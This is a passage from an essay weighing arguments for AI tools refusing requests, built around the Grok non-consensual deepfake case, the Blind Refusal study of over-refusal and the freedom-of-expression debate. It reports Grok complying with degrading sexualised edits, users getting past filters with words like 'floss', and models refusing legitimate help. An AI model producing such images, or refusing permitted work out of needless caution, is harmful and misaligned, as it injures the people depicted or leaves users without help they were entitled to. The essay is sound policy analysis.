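Regulators took much longer. Malaysia and other countries banned Grok, though some lifted their bans after xAI added safety measures, according to OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026). In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law and recommended that they suspend the image tool until they could show that its safeguards worked. The companies declined to suspend it but accepted other recommendations, including yearly outside audits. The commissioner says he lacks the power to enforce the law effectively,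 according to IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*.

The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, but by mid-October it had narrowed the case to illegal content and had not issued provisional findings, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom can't investigate images that people make on the separate Grok service because the Online Safety Act does not cover them.

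The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January to find out whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). In December, with the case still undecided, Vergnolle wrote that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok as a risk. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns X and xAI, alleging that it had misled consumers about safety and deliberately weakened Grok's safeguards to attract users (Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*).

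### From an hour's work to a sentence

To make a similar picture in a conventional image editor, somebody would have to find a photograph of another body in a matching pose and light, fit the face to it and hide the join. A practised retoucher might need an hour, and most people couldn't do it convincingly. At an hour each, the 1.8 million images in the New York Times' estimate would have occupied about a thousand people for a year. The hour is a guess, but even at ten minutes each, the work would have occupied more than 160 people for a year.

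AI had already removed most of this labour before Grok. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, trace the change from the face-swapping programs of 2017, which required considerable technical skill, to "nudify" apps that turn a yearbook photograph into a fake nude within minutes. One early app, DeepNude, had more than 95,000 active users. Ding and colleagues add that the early fakes were less realistic but still extremely harmful to the women they depicted. Easier tools therefore mainly increase the number of victims.

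Grok clearly made the harm much easier to commit, though it saved little work on the picture itself compared with a nudify app. Users didn't have to find an app, and until 8 January they didn't have to pay. The result also appeared under the victim's own post, where her friends and followers could see it. The public account had been able to edit photographs since the spring, so the technology alone can't explain the surge in January. The new button and Musk's example probably both contributed, but they came about a week apart, so their effects are hard to separate.

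### Consent and motive

X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" had bypassed their safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". Some users probably did, but AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* found that they didn't need to, because Grok responded to simple, direct requests. Bouchaud quotes instructions to put a girl in a bikini or in fishnets, which any system should be able to interpret easily.

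Reuters reporters then tested whether stating a bad purpose made a difference. In mid-January, after X announced its restrictions, nine of them uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another to the Grok chatbot and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In 17 of those 45 cases, the reporter had told it that the pictures would be used to degrade the person. In late January, it complied with 29 of 43 further requests. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every identical or nearly identical request.

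The rivals' refusals show that xAI could have recognised these requests, though the rivals may not always do so themselves. Ding and colleagues cite a Wired report that people had also used ChatGPT and Gemini to put women in bikinis. Reuters' prompts were also unusually easy to judge, since people outside a test rarely mention that the person in the photograph will be humiliated.

One reporter told Grok that he wanted a picture of a shy male colleague in a bikini to share around the office as a joke. Another asked for a picture of a friend's sister in a bikini, giving no reason but mentioning that she hadn't been asked for permission. The first request seems crueller, but both are wrong because the person in the picture hasn't agreed to it. An admirer who wanted the sister's picture for himself would wrong her as well. A woman who asks for a picture of herself in a bikini to make a former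 boyfriend jealous wrongs nobody, even if her motive is petty. For adults, then, consent usually decides whether a request is acceptable, but a sexual image of a child is unacceptable regardless of consent or motive.

Consent was probably rare. Bouchaud found that 97.5 per cent of replies mentioning Grok were to somebody else's post. That figure covers every kind of question to Grok, but at least a quarter of all mentions asked for images. CCDH did not examine the original photographs or establish consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, so its 3 million images must include some that harmed nobody. For example, someone may have edited his own holiday photograph.

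Grok could not use the photograph to tell such a person from a stranger. The Canadian commissioner held that a company needs a person's express consent before it makes a sexualised image of them. X and xAI had no way of obtaining that consent, and the commissioner accepted that checking it might be impractical on a general-purpose service. The only safe rule for a service that needs consent and can't check it is to refuse all sexual edits of real people. X adopted a rule of this kind, a content-based restriction like the banknote detector, in January when it barred its public account from making images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis".

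The rule also blocks some harmless uses. A swimwear shop can't use Grok to try a new design on a model who has agreed to it, and a woman can't see how she would look in a bikini before buying one. But the shop can take a photograph or use an ordinary editor, and the woman can try the bikini on. Losing these uses is minor compared with the harm to a schoolgirl who finds a fake nude of herself in her classmates' chat. False alarms are also a smaller problem when violations are common. In the earlier illustration, one in 22 of the check's flags was correct. If 41 per cent of requests broke the rule, 97 per cent of its flags would be correct.

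Considering intent can still help apply the rule in borderline cases. Conger and colleagues found that after the restrictions, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A leotard is ordinary on a gymnast but may be sexual when a user requests it for a picture of a colleague. The company told Canada's commissioner that it was testing a system that would consider the context of a prompt. Such a system could learn that "floss" means very little clothing. It would infer what the user means in order to predict what the picture will show.

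### Fraud and forged evidence

A content rule doesn't work for forged evidence. The landlord's picture of a smooth wall shows nobody who could object to it, and it becomes harmful only when he gives it to a court as a true record.

A rule against the content would therefore have to forbid repairing walls in pictures, adding dents to cars, changing the dates on letters and altering the totals on receipts. Film designers, teachers and people planning a renovation all make such edits. Refusing everyone would block far more legitimate uses than refusing sexual edits of real people, and refusing only the fraudsters would require knowing what each user plans to do. Most fraudsters won't say, so the maker usually can't recognise the harmful use. This makes the argument from preventing harm much weaker here.

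The picture of Martin Hale under arrest falls between these cases. Hale hasn't agreed to it and it may damage his reputation, so consent matters. But people make fun of politicians and neighbours without asking, and whether a realistic picture harms him depends largely on whether the user presents it as true.

Refusing requests for sexual images has worked, which shows that a company can prevent a great deal of harm when the harm is visible in the picture. But this success is poor evidence for intent-based refusal in general.

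### Where refused users go

Anyone Grok refuses can look for another tool. Ding and colleagues describe how, in February 2018, Reddit banned its deepfakes forum, which had more than 90,000 subscribers. Many members moved to a site called MrDeepFakes, which by 2023 hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people. It closed in 2025, but by then nudify apps had become a multimillion-dollar business. People have also modified open-weight image models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux into tens of thousands of versions designed to make such images, and no company can refuse the people who run these versions at home.

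Some of the movement was within xAI's own products, where the public account became stricter in January while the website and app went on making explicit images. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported in June, citing Wired, that dozens of sexual fakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's website, and that guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating openly. X also carried sexual AI images unrelated to Grok. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* quotes a question posted there about whether readers had ever wanted to see a neighbour undressed.

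How much this weakens the argument depends on how many refused users find a substitute. If a tool refuses 100 such requests and users make 60 of the images elsewhere, 40 people are spared. Refusal is useless as prevention only if nearly everybody goes elsewhere. Nobody seems to have measured how many do, and the available figures each cover only one service.

X told Canada's commissioner that its measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". The commissioner pointed out that this doesn't show how many images remained, because X hadn't given the starting total. AI Forensics found a much larger fall on the public account, but it measured the proportion of images that showed people in minimal attire, and X may have counted other things.

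The limit to paying users also seems to have reduced the number of images. According to AI Forensics, verified users made only 22 per cent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had carried on at the same rate and nobody had subscribed to continue, the limit would have cut the number of images by 78 per cent. Some people probably did subscribe, and AI Forensics complained that X had made money from the restriction instead of removing the capability. But Conger and colleagues confirm that the number of images fell significantly.

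Supporters of gun-blocking printers argue that friction stops casual offenders, even if determined ones find a way round it. The speed of the surge on X suggests that many of its users were casual. Nudify apps and Grok's editing feature were both available in early December, but the number of images rose fourteenfold only after the button and Musk's post made the practice easy and conspicuous. Some of the newcomers may have switched from other tools, but most probably had not, and it's unlikely that everyone who typed a few words under a stranger's photograph would otherwise have installed an open-weight model.

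Even a user who switches to another tool may do less damage. A picture made in a private app doesn't automatically appear under the victim's post, although the user can still send it to her colleagues or use it to blackmail her.

But friction works only if the alternatives are harder to use, and a nudify app takes minutes to use. Ding and colleagues therefore argue for looking at the whole system, including the app stores, search engines and payment companies that help people find and pay for these apps. When a measure targets only one app or website, another soon replaces it. A refusal by Grok prevents more harm if an app store has also removed the nearest substitute.

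Governments have begun to act against the substitutes. An EU ban on nudification tools took effect on 2 December 2026. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, it forbids companies to market an AI system for making nudified images, or one without reasonable safety measures to prevent them. It also forbids deployers to use a system to make them. The rule on safety measures covers general-purpose tools like Grok, whose makers never intended them to undress anyone. The European Parliament's proposed version exempted systems with effective safety measures and expressly applied only when the person depicted had not consented (European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*).

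Companies that break the EU ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But when Parliament approved the ban, it was unclear how national authorities and the EU's AI Office would divide the work of enforcing it, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*. Vergnolle doubts whether Europe needs a new rule before it has enforced its existing ones. The ban is too recent to have produced evidence about total harm, and it can't take back open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

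Other laws deal with the people who make the images or the sites that spread them. US federal law requires platforms to remove intimate images that victims report, and almost 50 states have their own laws. Ding and colleagues found that several of these criminalize creating such an image but don't clearly define who the creator is, so it's uncertain whether they apply to the person who types the prompt, the company that runs the model or both. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images. Britain also plans to ban nudification tools, but in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X*, Burton reports doubts about whether the ban will cover systems with many uses.

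On present evidence, refusal probably reduces the number of non-consensual sexual images, because it stops people who would not bother to look for another tool. Since the harm is serious and a content rule is a small burden, that reduction is enough to mean that a hosted service must refuse requests for them, even if most refused users went elsewhere.

### Complicity

Even if every refused user did go elsewhere, many people would still think it wrong to help. A shopkeeper who sells bolt cutters to a man who says he is going to steal a bicycle has taken part in the theft, even if another shop would have sold him a pair. If "someone else would have done it" excused him, it would excuse the other shopkeeper too, and neither would bear any responsibility for helping. People share responsibility for a wrong when they knowingly contribute to it and could easily have declined.

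Under this argument, Photoshop differs from a language-driven assistant. Adobe must always have known that some customers would use the clone tool to deceive people, but it could keep the tool from them only by withholding it from everybody. An assistant's maker, however, can have it decline a single request. For example, Grok produced the picture of the shy colleague after the user had said that the man would hate it.

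Grok also drew the picture, which is a larger contribution than selling a tool. X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. xAI then acted on this view in July by suing a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). The user surely does bear primary responsibility, but the company can still bear some. The commissioner held the companies accountable because they had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. The lawyer Jasmine Samra concludes more broadly that developers may have to answer for foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses.

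A defender of the companies can object that inferring a user's purpose isn't the same as knowing it. A classifier assigns a score, often to someone who has done nothing wrong, and no employee reads the conversation. The bicycle thief told the shopkeeper what he was going to do, but most users don't tell the assistant their plans. If a company were complicit whenever its software detected some grounds for suspicion, it would have to refuse many innocent people to avoid complicity.

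The objection is right about most single requests, but it fails when the user states the purpose, as the Reuters reporters did. The company chose to let its software receive such statements and act on them. If it then has the software ignore them, it can hardly claim ignorance of what the user intended.

A company can also know what is happening across many requests without being sure about any one of them. By 28 December X and xAI knew that people were using Grok to make these images. In an earlier privacy assessment, xAI had mentioned that a language model could generate realistic images for sexual exploitation, but had rated the risk of occasional sexualised deepfakes as low. A company that continues for eleven days after learning that a large share of its output looks like abuse accepts that it will help to harm many people, even if it can't name them in advance. It acts recklessly rather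 than with full knowledge, but people are ordinarily to blame for recklessness too.

No such pattern exists for photographs of walls. Most people who want a crack removed probably just want a better picture, so an assistant that removes one without asking why isn't complicit in fraud. If something else in the conversation looks suspicious, the assistant may ask what the picture is for, and the assistant's maker may set a cautious rule about what to do next. If the landlord replies that it's for the judge, the assistant must decline, even though he can still paint over the crack himself in Photoshop.

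## The argument from autonomy

A landlord who paints over a crack in a photo by hand has chosen to deceive the court, which can punish him if it finds out. If every image editor could detect and block the fraud, he would not have that choice. The legal scholar Michael Rich, in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, treats this as a basic difference between two ways of preventing crime. Lawmakers usually tell people that they "shouldn't" do something and punish those who do it anyway. With an impossibility structure, lawmakers ensure that people "can't" do it.

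According to the argument from autonomy, adults should normally be free to make and act on their own decisions, and a tool that judges their purposes takes away some of that freedom.

### What it costs to make a crime impossible

Rich does not oppose impossibility structures. They prevent harm, spare would-be offenders prison and apply to everyone alike, whereas police officers choose whom to stop. He considers drunk driving easy to prevent this way, because the law defines the offence by an alcohol level that a car could measure. But most crimes also depend on what the person intended, or on other facts that no device can measure perfectly. A device meant to prevent them will block some lawful acts, miss some crimes, or both.

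People lose some autonomy when they can no longer do something lawful, and also when they have to do something to show that they are innocent, such as blowing into a tube before their car will start. Rich regards compelling people to act as generally more intrusive than preventing them from acting.

A device that separates crimes from lawful acts also reduces privacy, because it collects information about acts that are nearly criminal. Prevention is also imperfect. The few people who get around the device are likely to be the most determined offenders, and the police may have shifted their focus to other crimes.

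Some lawbreaking does good. A driver may exceed the speed limit to get an injured person to hospital. Mildred and Richard Loving overturned Virginia's ban on interracial marriage by challenging their convictions for breaking it, which they could not have done if the state had made the offence impossible. Rich also worries that making an offence impossible would reduce debate about the law itself. A trial gives people an occasion to argue that a law is unjust, but someone who finds an option missing may not realise that the government removed it, and the law may never change if nobody complains.

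### The seat-belt interlock

Americans did complain about one such device. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes the interlock that appeared in new cars from August 1973. The engine would start only if the driver was seated and had latched the seat belt or pulled it out more than four inches. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) intended the interlock as a stopgap until airbags and other automatic protection were ready.

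At first the interlock worked. Observers at 138 sites in six metropolitan areas found that 59 per cent of drivers in 1974 cars with interlocks wore a belt, compared with 28 per cent in 1973 cars with only a buzzer and a light. But a study for NHTSA found that belt use in 1974 cars fell from 64 per cent in February to 41 per cent in November, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2013). Some systems had broken down, and many drivers had learned to defeat them. Only 54 per cent of the owners interviewed said they had not defeated theirs.

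The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports that the interlock's passenger-seat sensor could also mistake a bag of groceries for a person and keep the car from starting. In October 1974, after protests that included complaints about "Big Brotherism", Congress barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks. It also let drivers and dealers remove existing ones and limited the warning buzzer to eight seconds.

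The interlock's defeat was only partly a victory for autonomy. Drivers were also angry about a device that NHTSA had introduced in a hurry and hardly tested, and there were other ways to raise belt use. It reached 86 per cent by 2012, and the Transportation Research Board attributes most of the gains of the 1990s to stronger state laws and well-publicised enforcement. In Rich's terms, "shouldn't" (the laws) eventually raised belt use after "can't" (the interlock) had failed. But this took decades, and NHTSA estimates that each extra percentage point of belt use saves about 200 lives a year.

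### From a mandate to a company's policy

Rich's concept covers only government mandates. He limits it this way because the US Constitution restrains the state, interference by the state raises greater concerns about liberty, and only a mandate reaches nearly everyone. Congress made a similar distinction in 1974, when it stopped NHTSA from requiring interlocks but left manufacturers free to fit them. A buyer who disliked them could choose another car.

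Some of Rich's objections therefore do not apply when a private company refuses a request. For example, Rich wants people wrongly stopped by a government device to have a meaningful chance to challenge it, because the Constitution requires due process. A novelist whose request an AI assistant refuses generally has no due process claim against the company.

The loss of lawful conduct does apply to company refusals, and may be larger there. A legislature has to make something a crime, in public, before it can mandate a device to prevent it, whereas a company can refuse whatever it dislikes, as Adobe does with explicit nudity. The loss of privacy applies too, since a tool can assess a user's purpose only by processing what the user discloses. Prevention is less complete than under a mandate, because refused users can turn to another tool.

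The concern about losing beneficial lawbreaking applies only partly to AI assistants. An assistant that refuses to help plan a lunch-counter sit-in withholds some advice, but it doesn't make the sit-in impossible.

Whether people can debate the rule is harder to assess. Users can usually tell from a refusal that a rule exists, although a softer refusal can pass for an ordinary answer. In 1974, drivers whose cars wouldn't start because of the seat-belt interlock knew the cause and could write to Congress. Someone whom an assistant refuses may not know which rule applied, and has no vote over the company that set it.

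*Architecture as Crime Control* (Katyal, 2002) takes a more favourable view of prevention by design. Katyal points out that private designers already steer people without asking them, as when fast-food restaurants install hard chairs so that customers will leave sooner. He argues that no architecture is neutral, because every design favours some groups, and that society does better to make such choices openly and deliberately. This is a good reason for AI companies to publish their policies, but a weaker one for them to judge users' purposes, since a hard chair affects all customers regardless of why they came.

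### The argument and its strands

Applied to AI tools, the argument runs as follows.

1. Adults are entitled to decide what to do, and to do it without anyone's permission, unless they would wrong somebody else.
2. This entitlement covers writing and making pictures, for which many people now depend on AI tools.
3. A tool that helps only when its maker accepts the user's apparent purpose makes those people seek permission.
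4. So the maker needs a justification for refusing that goes beyond disapproval of the purpose.

The first premise makes an exception for purposes that wrong others, so the argument does not protect a man who wants a fake nude of a colleague. It does protect people whose harmless requests look suspicious, and people whose purposes are foolish, eccentric or private. One reply to the third premise is that users can choose another tool. The conclusion requires only a justification, which harm to third parties can sometimes provide.

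One of the several interests involved is choosing your own ends. Suppose a healthy man of fifty wants to cross a mountain range alone in winter and asks an assistant to plan the route. It may warn him that he could die. If it then refuses, for his own good, to help, its maker has decided how much risk he should take with his own life. The interlock did the same to drivers, although complying caused them little more than a few seconds' inconvenience.

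People also have an interest in not having to explain themselves. The woman who restored a date on a family photograph did not have to disclose the inheritance dispute to use Photoshop. Requiring a reason is hardest on people whose reasons are innocent but painful or confidential, such as a lawyer with a client's secrets or a wife secretly planning to leave a violent husband. Like sober drivers taking a breath test, they have to prove their innocence when nobody had good reason to doubt it, and some would rather go without help.

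Another argument concerns responsibility. If the software's refusal is the only thing that stops someone from forging a letter, that person has not shown any honesty. Rich makes the related point that society teaches that an act is wrong partly by punishing people who commit it. The better a device prevents the act, the fewer chances society has to teach that lesson.

A forger's interest in having a chance to resist temptation is a poor reason to help him. His victim's interest in keeping her savings outweighs it, and he will find other temptations. Rich himself warns against overstating the point about drunk driving, because people could still be punished for other kinds of reckless driving. Responsibility counts for more when the user will bear the consequences, as the mountain walker will.

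### A novelist locked out of her draft

Writers also need privacy while they draft, because a draft contains things they may never show anyone. In 2022 a Chinese novelist known by the pseudonym Mitu said the office program WPS had locked her out of an unpublished manuscript of 1.3 million characters. Feng reports in *Chinese word processor WPS accused of censorship* that the program displayed the message "the file may contain sensitive content and access has been disabled". Microsoft Word could still open the manuscript. Mitu said that after she reported the problem, the company apologised, restored her access within two days and told her the file was not problematic.

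Mitu and Kingsoft, which makes WPS, disagree about what the software had checked. Global Voices' *A Chinese office platform confirms that users' files on its cloud server* (2022) quotes Mitu's complaint that the file was on her own computer and that she hadn't shared it. She later explained that it had synchronised with an older version stored on the WPS platform. Kingsoft denied that it censors or locks files on users' own machines. *Office Suite Provider Kingsoft Denies Deleting User Data* (Shi, 2022) reports the company's claim that it had blocked a link allegedly used to share illegal documents.

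A Beijing News reporter tested the program and found that pressing the "share" button sent a document to the company's server and triggered an automatic check. If the document contained sensitive material, the link led to a notice denying access. This supports Kingsoft's account of how the system normally works, but the reporter could not explain why it had affected Mitu's local copy. Caixin's *Kingsoft Word Processor Scandal Raises Awkward Questions for Cloud Firms* (2022) notes that the company admitted suspending the file on suspicion that it broke the law. Both sides therefore agree that Kingsoft blocked a file but disagree about whether the block affected a private draft.

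Kingsoft said that Chinese law obliges it to review what people distribute through its platform. Companies also run such checks for reasons of their own. In October 2017 Google locked some people out of their documents after an update "incorrectly flagged a small percentage of Google Docs as abusive", a spokesperson told Fortune (2017). Google fixed the mistake the same day and said its checks protect against viruses, malware and other abusive content.

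Both companies blocked files by their content, and as far as anyone has shown, neither was judging intent. Their word processors had no other information about the writer's purpose. A tool that judges intent needs more information. The surrounding chapters, the author's notes and last week's conversation about the ending would help it tell a murder scene from a murder plan. Giving the tool more context makes its judgement more accurate, but it also makes the novelist's writing less private.

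Rich's worry about nearly criminal conduct applies to crime writers, whose notes are full of it. Tracking dots threaten the anonymity of printed pages, whereas a check on drafts and prompts reaches sentences the writer might soon have deleted. Companies could limit the damage by running checks on the user's own computer where possible and deleting the results. They could also block only sharing, so that a mistaken flag never locks writers out of their own work.

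### Help with breaking bad rules

People sometimes need help breaking a rule they ought to break. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether language models give that help. They had a model write 1,290 requests in which an imaginary user asks for practical help evading a rule. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, schools, employers and landlords.

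In the control cases, the rule was fair and its author had the right to impose it. In the others, something undermined the rule:

- The authority had no right to impose it.
- Its content was unjust or absurd.
- Somebody was applying it unfairly, for example retroactively.
- The rule was sound but the user had a compelling reason for an exception.

Automated checks removed requests where a reasonable person could plausibly defend the rule, and marked those that called for knowledge dangerous in itself, such as how to break into a computer. Pattison and colleagues then sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families. Another model judged whether each answer contained advice the user could act on. Sympathy, or a suggestion to consult a lawyer, counted as a refusal. Two human reviewers agreed closely with these judgements on a sample of 200.

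| Requests | Helped to evade a bad rule | Helped to evade a sound rule |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24.6% | 4.2% |
| Without independently dangerous content | 40.4% | About 7% |

Danger therefore explains some of the refusals but not most of them. Models refused to help with a bad rule about 60 per cent of the time even when the request called for no dangerous knowledge. Over half of the refusals discussed the problem with the rule. Models helped least often, 22.7 per cent of the time, when users had a compelling reason for an exception, like Rich's driver on the way to hospital.

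"Blind" is still too strong a word. Models were far too cautious by the study's standard, but they were almost six times as likely to help with a bad rule as with a sound one, so the difference had some effect on their responses.

That standard also assumes that the landlord was discriminating, which the researchers could stipulate because they wrote the stories. In practice, a model has only the tenant's word for it, and tenants can be mistaken or lie. Some of the answers counted as refusals may also have been good advice, since a tenant with a strong case may do better in court than by breaking the lease.

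The percentages come from invented requests, given to the models without the instructions a commercial product would normally add, so they can't show how often real users meet such refusals. The check for dangerous content may also have flagged too many requests, which would leave an unusually mild group in the second row of the table. Because the researchers kept only obvious injustices, the study doesn't show how models treat the less clear-cut rules that people more often argue about. It does establish that a model can describe what is wrong with a rule and still refuse to help somebody get round it.

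### "Use something else"

The usual reply to complaints about autonomy is that nobody has to use a particular tool. *Blind Refusal* gives this reply some support. The GPT-5.4 models helped with between 7.7 and 10.8 per cent of requests to evade a bad rule, while Grok-4 helped with 58 per cent. In one published example, a journalist under an authoritarian government wants to evade censorship. One model gave useful advice and another refused the same request. Mitu also had a choice, since she could open her novel in Word.

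But a more permissive tool isn't necessarily better at telling good rules from bad, and a user who switches to escape one company's caution may get a tool that helps people evade both. Grok-4 also helped with a third of the requests to evade sound rules. In the study, Gemini and Claude did best at considering whether a rule was legitimate, but no model often helped users evade bad rules while rarely helping them evade good ones.

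Choice also depends on how much the companies' refusals overlap. Suppose that three companies dominate the market and each refuses a fifth of the legitimate requests that novelists make. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will refuse fewer than one of these requests in a hundred, and a novelist who tries each company in turn will nearly always get help. If they all follow the same rule, they will refuse the same fifth, and switching will not help, even though the market appears competitive.

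The real market is somewhere between these extremes. The models in *Blind Refusal* differ widely, but its averages by company don't reveal how often one model answered what all the others refused. Law can remove the choice too. Global Voices reports the view of many Chinese users that no program connected to a cloud server was safe from checks, because the law applied to all of them. (Open-weight models widen the choice for people with the skill and equipment to run them.)

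Pattison and colleagues point out a further loss that switching doesn't repair. People used to ask in public forums how to deal with an unfair landlord, and the answers stayed there for others to find. If they now ask a model in private and it refuses, the next tenant can find neither the question nor an answer.

An employee may have no choice of software. The study classes the workplace as a voluntary authority because people choose to join it, but few would change jobs to avoid a word processor. The closest evidence again comes from cars. Researchers fitted commercial fleet vehicles with a device that prevented unbelted drivers from shifting into gear for up to eight seconds, and belt use rose by 20 percentage points. An earlier study found that drivers were less likely to try to disable such a system in a rental car than in their own.

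An employer may already tell employees how to do their work, so a restriction the employer wants takes away little of their freedom. A refusal by the software's maker is different when it stops work the employer has asked for. A lawyer whose firm requires her to use one assistant can't switch to another when it won't discuss a criminal brief she has to finish. A firm that requires such a tool should at least negotiate rules that fit its work and leave staff another way to do the job.

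### Does anyone owe the user help?

A second reply is that the people who make these tools have autonomy too. A painter may decline a commission, and the staff of an AI company may not want to produce propaganda for a cause they detest. This interest matters, but it carries less weight as a service becomes harder to avoid. Hardly anyone, for example, would let a town's only electricity company cut off a household because the company disapproved of what the family wrote on its computer.

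A related reply is that nobody is owed a collaborator. A novelist can't demand that a friend write her next chapter, and it isn't obvious that she can demand it of a company. This reply is convincing when the tool would do the creative work, such as drawing a picture from a description, since a user who is refused is no worse off than before asking.

The claim that a refusal only withholds help fails when the tool blocks users from something they already have. Mitu wanted to open her novel, not have Kingsoft write it, and the interlock kept people from driving cars they owned. An assistant that declines to draft a scene has withheld help, but a program that won't open the finished scene has interfered with the author's own work, which needs a much stronger justification. Checking spelling or adjusting contrast is closer to opening a file than to commissioning a picture, so a company has less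 reason to ask what those requests are for.

### Being asked or being blocked

Where a company has reason for concern, it can block a type of request for everybody or have the tool ask what the user intends. A fixed block avoids accusing individual users or making them explain themselves, but it also stops those who have a good explanation. Ripps, whose photograph of a receipt included some cash, would surely have preferred to be asked.

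Rich's framework supports both sides here. He considers a compelled action more intrusive than a simple prohibition, and having to explain yourself is a compelled action. But he also wants people to have a chance to be heard when a device makes a mistake about them, and asking them a question gives them that chance.

Whether it is respectful to ask users their purpose depends on what the tool would otherwise have done. Asking gives users a chance to explain themselves if the tool would have refused, but adds a demand for reasons if it would have helped. An assistant that questioned everyone who wanted a crack removed from a photograph would demand reasons from thousands of decorators with innocent purposes.

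The answer must also be able to change the outcome. A company that refuses all sexual edits of real people should say so instead of inviting an explanation that it will ignore. The company may have good reason to ignore explanations since, as Rich notes, any exception to a prohibition invites abuse.

A tool can sometimes avoid both asking users for their reasons and blocking them completely. In 2012 BMW told American regulators that drivers would probably accept a seat-belt interlock most readily if it let them drive slowly without a belt, such as to the mailbox. Safe-completion is a similar compromise, since users can get general guidance without giving a reason.

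## The argument from free expression

When a social network removes a post, its author may still have a copy and people who read it can object, but if an AI tool refuses to write the post, other people never learn what it would have said. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe this difference in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, their study of 14 generative tools. Online communities mostly take down what people have posted, while the tools block the prompt or hold back the result. ChatGPT, for example, turned down more than 250,000 requests for images of US political campaigns before the 2024 election. Some of those images would have been deceptive and others harmless jokes, but nobody can check how many of each because the images don't exist.

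Most of what people ask a chatbot to write reaches no audience unless they choose to share it. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024), in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, argue that this makes one common reason for restricting speech, how widely it spreads, less pressing for a chatbot than for a social network. They still want chatbots to refuse to write bomb-making manuals. A refusal also doesn't silence anyone completely, because users can still write the text themselves. And it can stop some harms early, whereas removing a fake nude after a whole school has seen it does the victim little good.

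Jacob Mchangama, who directs the think tank The Future of Free Speech, calls blocking speech before it exists "Preemptive Safetyism". In *People want AI regulation*, an article for the American free-speech group FIRE, he prefers to treat AI as "a powerful but neutral tool" and to punish people who use it for fraud or harassment. This is close to the value-neutrality thesis, but his case doesn't depend on it, because someone who thinks every tool embodies values can still object to losing lawful speech.

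### The premises and the human-rights test

The argument can be set out in five steps.

1. Freedom of expression covers seeking and receiving ideas as well as publishing them.
2. Many people now depend on AI tools to find information, write and make pictures.
3. A refusal can prevent a lawful work from coming into existence, before any audience can judge it.
4. Anyone who restricts lawful expression should have a clear rule, a legitimate aim and no milder way of achieving that aim.
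5. So a toolmaker should refuse to help with lawful expression only when the refusal meets those conditions.

The first and fourth premises come from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty. A restriction on speech must first pass a test of legality, meaning that people can tell from a published rule what it forbids. It must also serve a legitimate aim, and the treaty allows only the protection of the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals. Finally, it must be necessary and proportionate, meaning that it restricts speech as little as possible and does no more harm than the aim justifies.

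Suppose an assistant refuses to make a realistic picture of Martin Hale's arrest. The refusal passes the test of legality if the company has published a rule against false pictures of real people committing crimes. Protecting Hale's reputation is a legitimate aim. Whether the refusal is necessary depends on the user's purpose. A satirist could make the same joke with an obvious cartoon, so the assistant should offer one instead of just refusing. A cartoon would be useless to someone who wants to deceive Hale's employer, so refusing the realistic picture is the mildest response that would protect Hale.

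The treaty binds states, while companies have only a responsibility to respect human rights under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not legally binding. The fourth premise is therefore a moral claim when it concerns a company. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) adapt the test by accepting a detailed public policy in place of a law. They admit that it's uncertain how far these standards apply to chatbots, whose conversations are usually private. They prefer the treaty to the US First Amendment as a global standard because the amendment protects some speech that many other democracies forbid.

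### Rules that are hard to find

Most companies would struggle to pass the test of legality. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues examined the policies of eight AI companies in 2025. xAI had no rule on hate speech. Of the other seven, only Mistral AI listed exactly which groups its rule protected, and its separate terms of service ended a similar list with "etc." None of the seven explained which legitimate aim its rule served. The researchers credited Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with trying to reduce unnecessary refusals, but the companies described that work in other documents.

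Users may also have trouble finding the rules. Gao and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, collected 51 web pages about the 14 tools in late 2024 and found moderation rules on 44 of them. The policies of twelve tools made users responsible for whatever the tool produced. Only five clearly explained how to appeal without going to court, and most of those appeals were for restricted accounts rather than blocked prompts. DreamStudio, an image generator, advised users unhappy with a blurred picture to try a different prompt.

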